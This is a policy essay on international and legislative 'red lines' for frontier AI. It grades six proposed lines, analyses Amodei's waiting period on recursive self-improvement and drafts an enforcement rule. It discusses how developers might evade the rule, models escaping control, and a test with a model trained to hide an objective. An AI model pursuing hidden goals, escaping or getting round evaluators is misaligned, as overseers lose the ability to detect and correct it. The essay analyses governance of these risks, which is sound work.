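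At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres gave countries a new deadline of one year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). But Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that he is stepping down after ten years, so his successor will have to hold governments to the date. The American position is a bigger obstacle. In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

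Two weeks before the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered signatures for the Paris Call. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Other lists that week had six countries and ten companies. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*.

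The companies that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' known risks and to have ways of shutting the models down, even during training and internal use. They agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the signatories set no shared risk limits. The Paris Call therefore contains no red line. It could still help enforce one, because the signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents and the governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers.

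### How the six lines compare

The table grades six red lines that recur in these proposals, mostly in the Global Call's wording. The grades are this reference's own judgements of how well each property works today. "Strong" means the property would restrain a target with a real motive to cross the line, and "weak" means it would hardly matter. The table omits assurance because the proposals offer very little to a target that complies.

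| Line | Specificity | Verifiability | Precommitted consequence | Audience cost | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | **Strong.** Either a person orders the launch or nobody does. | **Weak.** States guard their launch systems more closely than almost anything else. | **Weak.** Nobody has named a penalty. | **Medium.** Voters would object, but might never find out. | **Strong.** The United States and China made the same declaration, and neither gains by breaking it. |
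| No autonomous self-replication | **Weak.** Models acquire the necessary abilities one at a time. | **Medium.** Good tests exist, but an escaped copy could be hard to find. | **Weak.** Anthropic's old threshold became a prompt for more testing. | **Medium.** An escape would cause an outcry, but a test result causes hardly any. | **Medium.** No company wants its model to escape, but all want the skills that would make escape possible. |
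| No release of models that give serious help with mass-casualty weapons | **Medium.** "Serious help" depends on what the user already knows. | **Medium.** Outsiders can question a model, but cannot safely build the weapon. | **Medium.** The European Commission can order a withdrawal, but must first decide to. | **Strong.** Hardly anyone would defend a company whose model had helped in an attack. | **Medium.** Safeguards lose a company few customers, but one careless release defeats them all. |
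| No recursive self-improvement without human control | **Weak.** Companies automate their research gradually. | **Weak.** Companies keep the best evidence secret, and estimates vary widely. | **Weak.** Anthropic met its own threshold and did not have to stop. | **Weak.** Investors may profit from a crossing. | **Weak.** A company that crosses alone may gain a decisive lead. |
| No uncontrolled release of cyberattack agents | **Medium.** The Global Call describes the attacks well, but not what "uncontrolled" means. | **Medium.** Attacks leave traces, but these may not identify the model. | **Weak.** Criminal law mainly reaches the attacker, and seldom the developer. | **Medium.** Business customers are among the likely victims. | **Weak.** Governments want such tools for themselves. |
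| No undisclosed impersonation of people | **Strong.** Either the user gets a notice or there is none. | **Medium.** Anyone can test a company's chatbot, but a swindler's is harder to find. | **Medium.** EU law provides for fines, but an official must bring a case. | **Medium.** People resent being fooled, if they notice. | **Medium.** A company that discloses may lose sales to one that does not. |

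A red line needs detection and punishment only in proportion to the temptation to cross it, so adding up the grades would be a mistake. The nuclear line can work without either because a state gains so little by crossing it.

Even the impersonation line is more tempting to cross than it seems. In a field experiment published in 2019, Xueming Luo and colleagues had either people or chatbots make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots sold as much as skilled staff when customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot. When the call began with that disclosure, sales fell by about 80%. Customers are more used to chatbots now, so the loss may be smaller, but a company that discloses still has a reason to want a law requiring its rivals to do the same.

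Tests for the weapons line have to come before release if a developer plans to publish a model's files for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the files afterward and a penalty would come too late. Specialists could make those tests more exact. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, in March 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing ways to misuse AI for chemical weapons.

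One of the Global Call's examples for cyberattacks is AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws consistently faster than defenders can patch them. This line is hard to apply because the threshold shifts with defenders' speed. A model could cross it without changing if software companies became slower at issuing patches. Defenders also need AI that finds flaws, so banning that ability would hurt them too.

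No line gets a strong grade for its consequence, and the line on recursive self-improvement is weak on every property. It would also restrain the leading companies most, so it is the most useful one to try to improve.

### Amodei's speed limit

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five elements for an American law on frontier AI. Companies would assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The government could hold back models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. The law would also limit how fast recursive self-improvement could proceed.

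In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI models write code for filtering training data, as they have done for years. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without anyone intervening or understanding what is happening. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far, and he wants a principled way to draw a line before that point. He suggests requiring a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

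This replaces the question of how automated the research is, which nobody can answer precisely, with a count of days. The 14-day rule for embryos does the same for the question of when an individual begins to exist.

A waiting period slows a company less than its length suggests, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. During a 60-day wait, the company does work that the new model would have finished in 40 days, so it loses 20. In general, a wait of W days delays a company by

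W × (1 − 1/s)

where s is the speed-up from the new model. Over six generations of models, a 60-day wait would cost 120 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar figure using a much more detailed model from the AI Futures Project. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that Anthropic's 14-day version would delay it by 37 days. Lifland, also using the AI Futures Project's work, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two months.

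These delays are much shorter than Amodei had hoped for. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By the formula above, gaining a year over six generations would require waiting about 180 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but offers only to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

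### A draft of the line

The draft below keeps Amodei's waiting period, adds a longer one, and replaces most of the agency's discretion with fixed rules. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Limit | No AI system may build a more capable successor without human control. |
| Quantity measured | The number of days between the end of a model's training and its first use in making later models more capable. Also the factor by which AI has sped up the company's progress. |
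| Measurer | Embedded evaluators. A public agency assigns them, and all frontier developers pay for them through a common fund. |
| Trigger | A new model beats, by a set margin on agreed tests, every model that has already completed its wait. |
| Automatic consequence | The company may not use the model in capability research for 60 days. The wait is 180 days if the evaluators cannot rule out that AI has doubled the company's pace. Each day of early use adds ten days. |
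| Who may waive it | Two-thirds of the agency's board, with published reasons, may shorten a 180-day wait, but never below 60 days. The company has no say. |
| How rivals are bound | The law covers every domestic developer above a compute threshold. The government offers other countries the same terms, and denies chips and cloud services to foreign developers that refuse them. |
| When it ends | When evaluators can reliably find faults that other researchers have deliberately hidden in models. |

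Evaluators can get the dates from a company's records, but deciding which uses count is harder. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's 14-day promise covers research "aimed at" improving future models but allows safety work to continue. But when a model repairs training software for a safety team, the repair also helps everyone else who uses that software. A company would therefore have to keep exempt safety work on separate machines and let the evaluators see what leaves those machines.

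The trigger compares a new model with those that have completed their waits. If it compared each model only with the one before, a company could avoid the rule through a series of small improvements, each within the margin, with no limit on their total.

The longer wait would apply to Anthropic today, because METR's evidence does not rule out a doubling. OpenAI set a much higher threshold. Under its April 2025 framework, it would halt development if AI produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. Crossing OpenAI's threshold may be the better sign of a runaway process, but evaluators would then have very little time to act.

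The draft punishes cheating with delay because a rich company can easily pay a fine but cannot recover lost time. With the figures above, a company gains a third of a day from each day of early use and loses three and a third days from ten extra days of waiting, so the punishment is ten times the gain. In the compliance model, the company stays behind the line as long as cheating raises the chance of punishment by more than ten percentage points. Evaluators with daily access to the records should be able to raise it that much, provided the agency acts on what they find.

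The ending condition gives companies some assurance that the rule will not outlast its purpose. In 2025 a group at Anthropic tried out a test of this kind. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could not examine the model's training data or inner workings, failed. Evaluators would need to find hidden objectives reliably in much stronger models before anyone relaxed the wait.

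### Three objections to the draft

Bank regulators learned that a trigger can come too late, and the draft has the same weakness in one place. The basic 60-day wait begins before the company uses the model, so it does not start late. But METR needed eleven weeks to estimate the speed-up at Anthropic, which is longer than that wait. The draft would have to keep the model out of research until the evaluators report, which would also give the company a reason to hand over its records quickly. It would also have to treat partly trained versions as the same model, or staff could start using one a week before training ended. Even then, a company could speed up its research by giving an old model better tools. That would not trigger a wait, and the evaluators would notice the faster pace only months later.

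A harder problem to fix is that the people best placed to enforce the line would also gain if it were crossed. Staff and investors own shares. The American government wants to stay ahead of China, and Trump told the UN in September, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times. A president with that view could fill the agency's board with people who would shorten every wait to 60 days.

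The draft could reduce this danger by giving more people the power to act. A company observing its own waiting period loses if a rival cheats, so the law could let it demand an inspection of that rival. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, so state attorneys general could enforce state versions of the rule. The Netherlands and Japan, which both signed the Paris Call, also have some leverage because chipmakers need their machines to produce the most advanced chips.

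Investors may also object less than their interests suggest. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delays, according to Parekh. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and a delay of weeks is easier to accept than one of years. But better drafting will not make the rule work if the government that hosts the companies does not want it to.

Some of the AI researchers interviewed in 2025 raised the remaining objection, that a line drawn early blocks useful work. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for almost nine months because it feared misuse. Developers have since released far more capable models, and a law that stopped progress at GPT-2 would have done much more harm than good.

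The draft does less damage if it is wrong, because it delays models without forbidding any ability. Suppose AI has sped up a company's work by a factor of 1.7, but the evaluators cannot rule out 2. The company waits 180 days where 60 would have been enough, and in the earlier example it loses 40 days of progress per model. The wait might also affect customers. If the company sold the model during the wait, rivals could use it for their own research, so the company might have to delay the release too, and medical researchers would get the model months later. That is a substantial loss, but people can make up for a few months' delay, and they might not be able to undo a loss of control.

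### The case for other tools

Some people would rather not draw red lines at all. The danger from a model depends on its safeguards, its users and how many copies are running, all of which can change within weeks. A red line permits a model just below it and forbids one just above, though the two may be almost equally dangerous. It also encourages companies to concentrate on the listed dangers and neglect the rest. Aviation regulators instead require manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and leave the design to the engineers. The latest diplomatic proposals are closer to this approach, since both Guterres and the signatories of the Paris Call want a common framework for managing risk.

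Continuous risk assessment works for aircraft because engineers have decades of data on how parts fail, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Suppose a regulator accepts a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. If one expert puts the risk from a model at one in 100,000 and another at one in 1,000, the regulator's decision depends on which expert it believes, and the company has an incentive to hire the one with the lower estimate. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

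An assessment that can block a model also includes a limit, the level of risk at which the regulator refuses. In practice, the regulator must choose whether to state that limit as a probability or as something an inspector can count. Until risk estimates improve, a count will be harder to manipulate than a probability, though it will sometimes be a poor measure of the danger.

Liability would remove the need to choose a threshold. If companies had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a reason to take every precaution worth its cost, including ones no regulator had thought of. They also know their own models better than any official does. In a 1984 article, the economist Steven Shavell found that liability works better than regulation when companies know more about the risks than regulators do, but worse when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause or might escape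 being sued.

Both of these problems are severe for AI catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $100 billion. A company worth $1.5 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $15 billion. A $40 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be worth it for society, but not for the company. Victims of an engineered disease might also be unable to prove which model helped create it, and if people lost control of AI altogether, there might be no court to hear the case.

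The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts could award punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. Companies would then pay for that risk while they still could. The approach depends on small accidents happening first and on juries correctly judging how bad they could have been.

Amodei supports both liability and regulation and thinks neither is enough alone. He would not let a company escape liability just by complying with an AI law. Mowshowitz agrees, because a company's incentives under liability do not match the public's. A red line could also make lawsuits easier to decide, since a court judging whether a company took reasonable care could ask whether the company crossed the line.

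The economist Martin Weitzman offered a more general test in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which compared charging polluters with capping their emissions. If a little more pollution does only a little more harm, a charge is usually better, because the regulator loses little by misjudging the amount. If harm rises steeply beyond some point, a cap is safer. Undisclosed impersonation mostly resembles the first case, with many small harms and victims who can sue, so liability and fines could deter much of it. Recursive self-improvement may resemble the second. Nobody knows where the steep rise in harm would begin, which is a reason to set the cap well before the point where most experts expect it.
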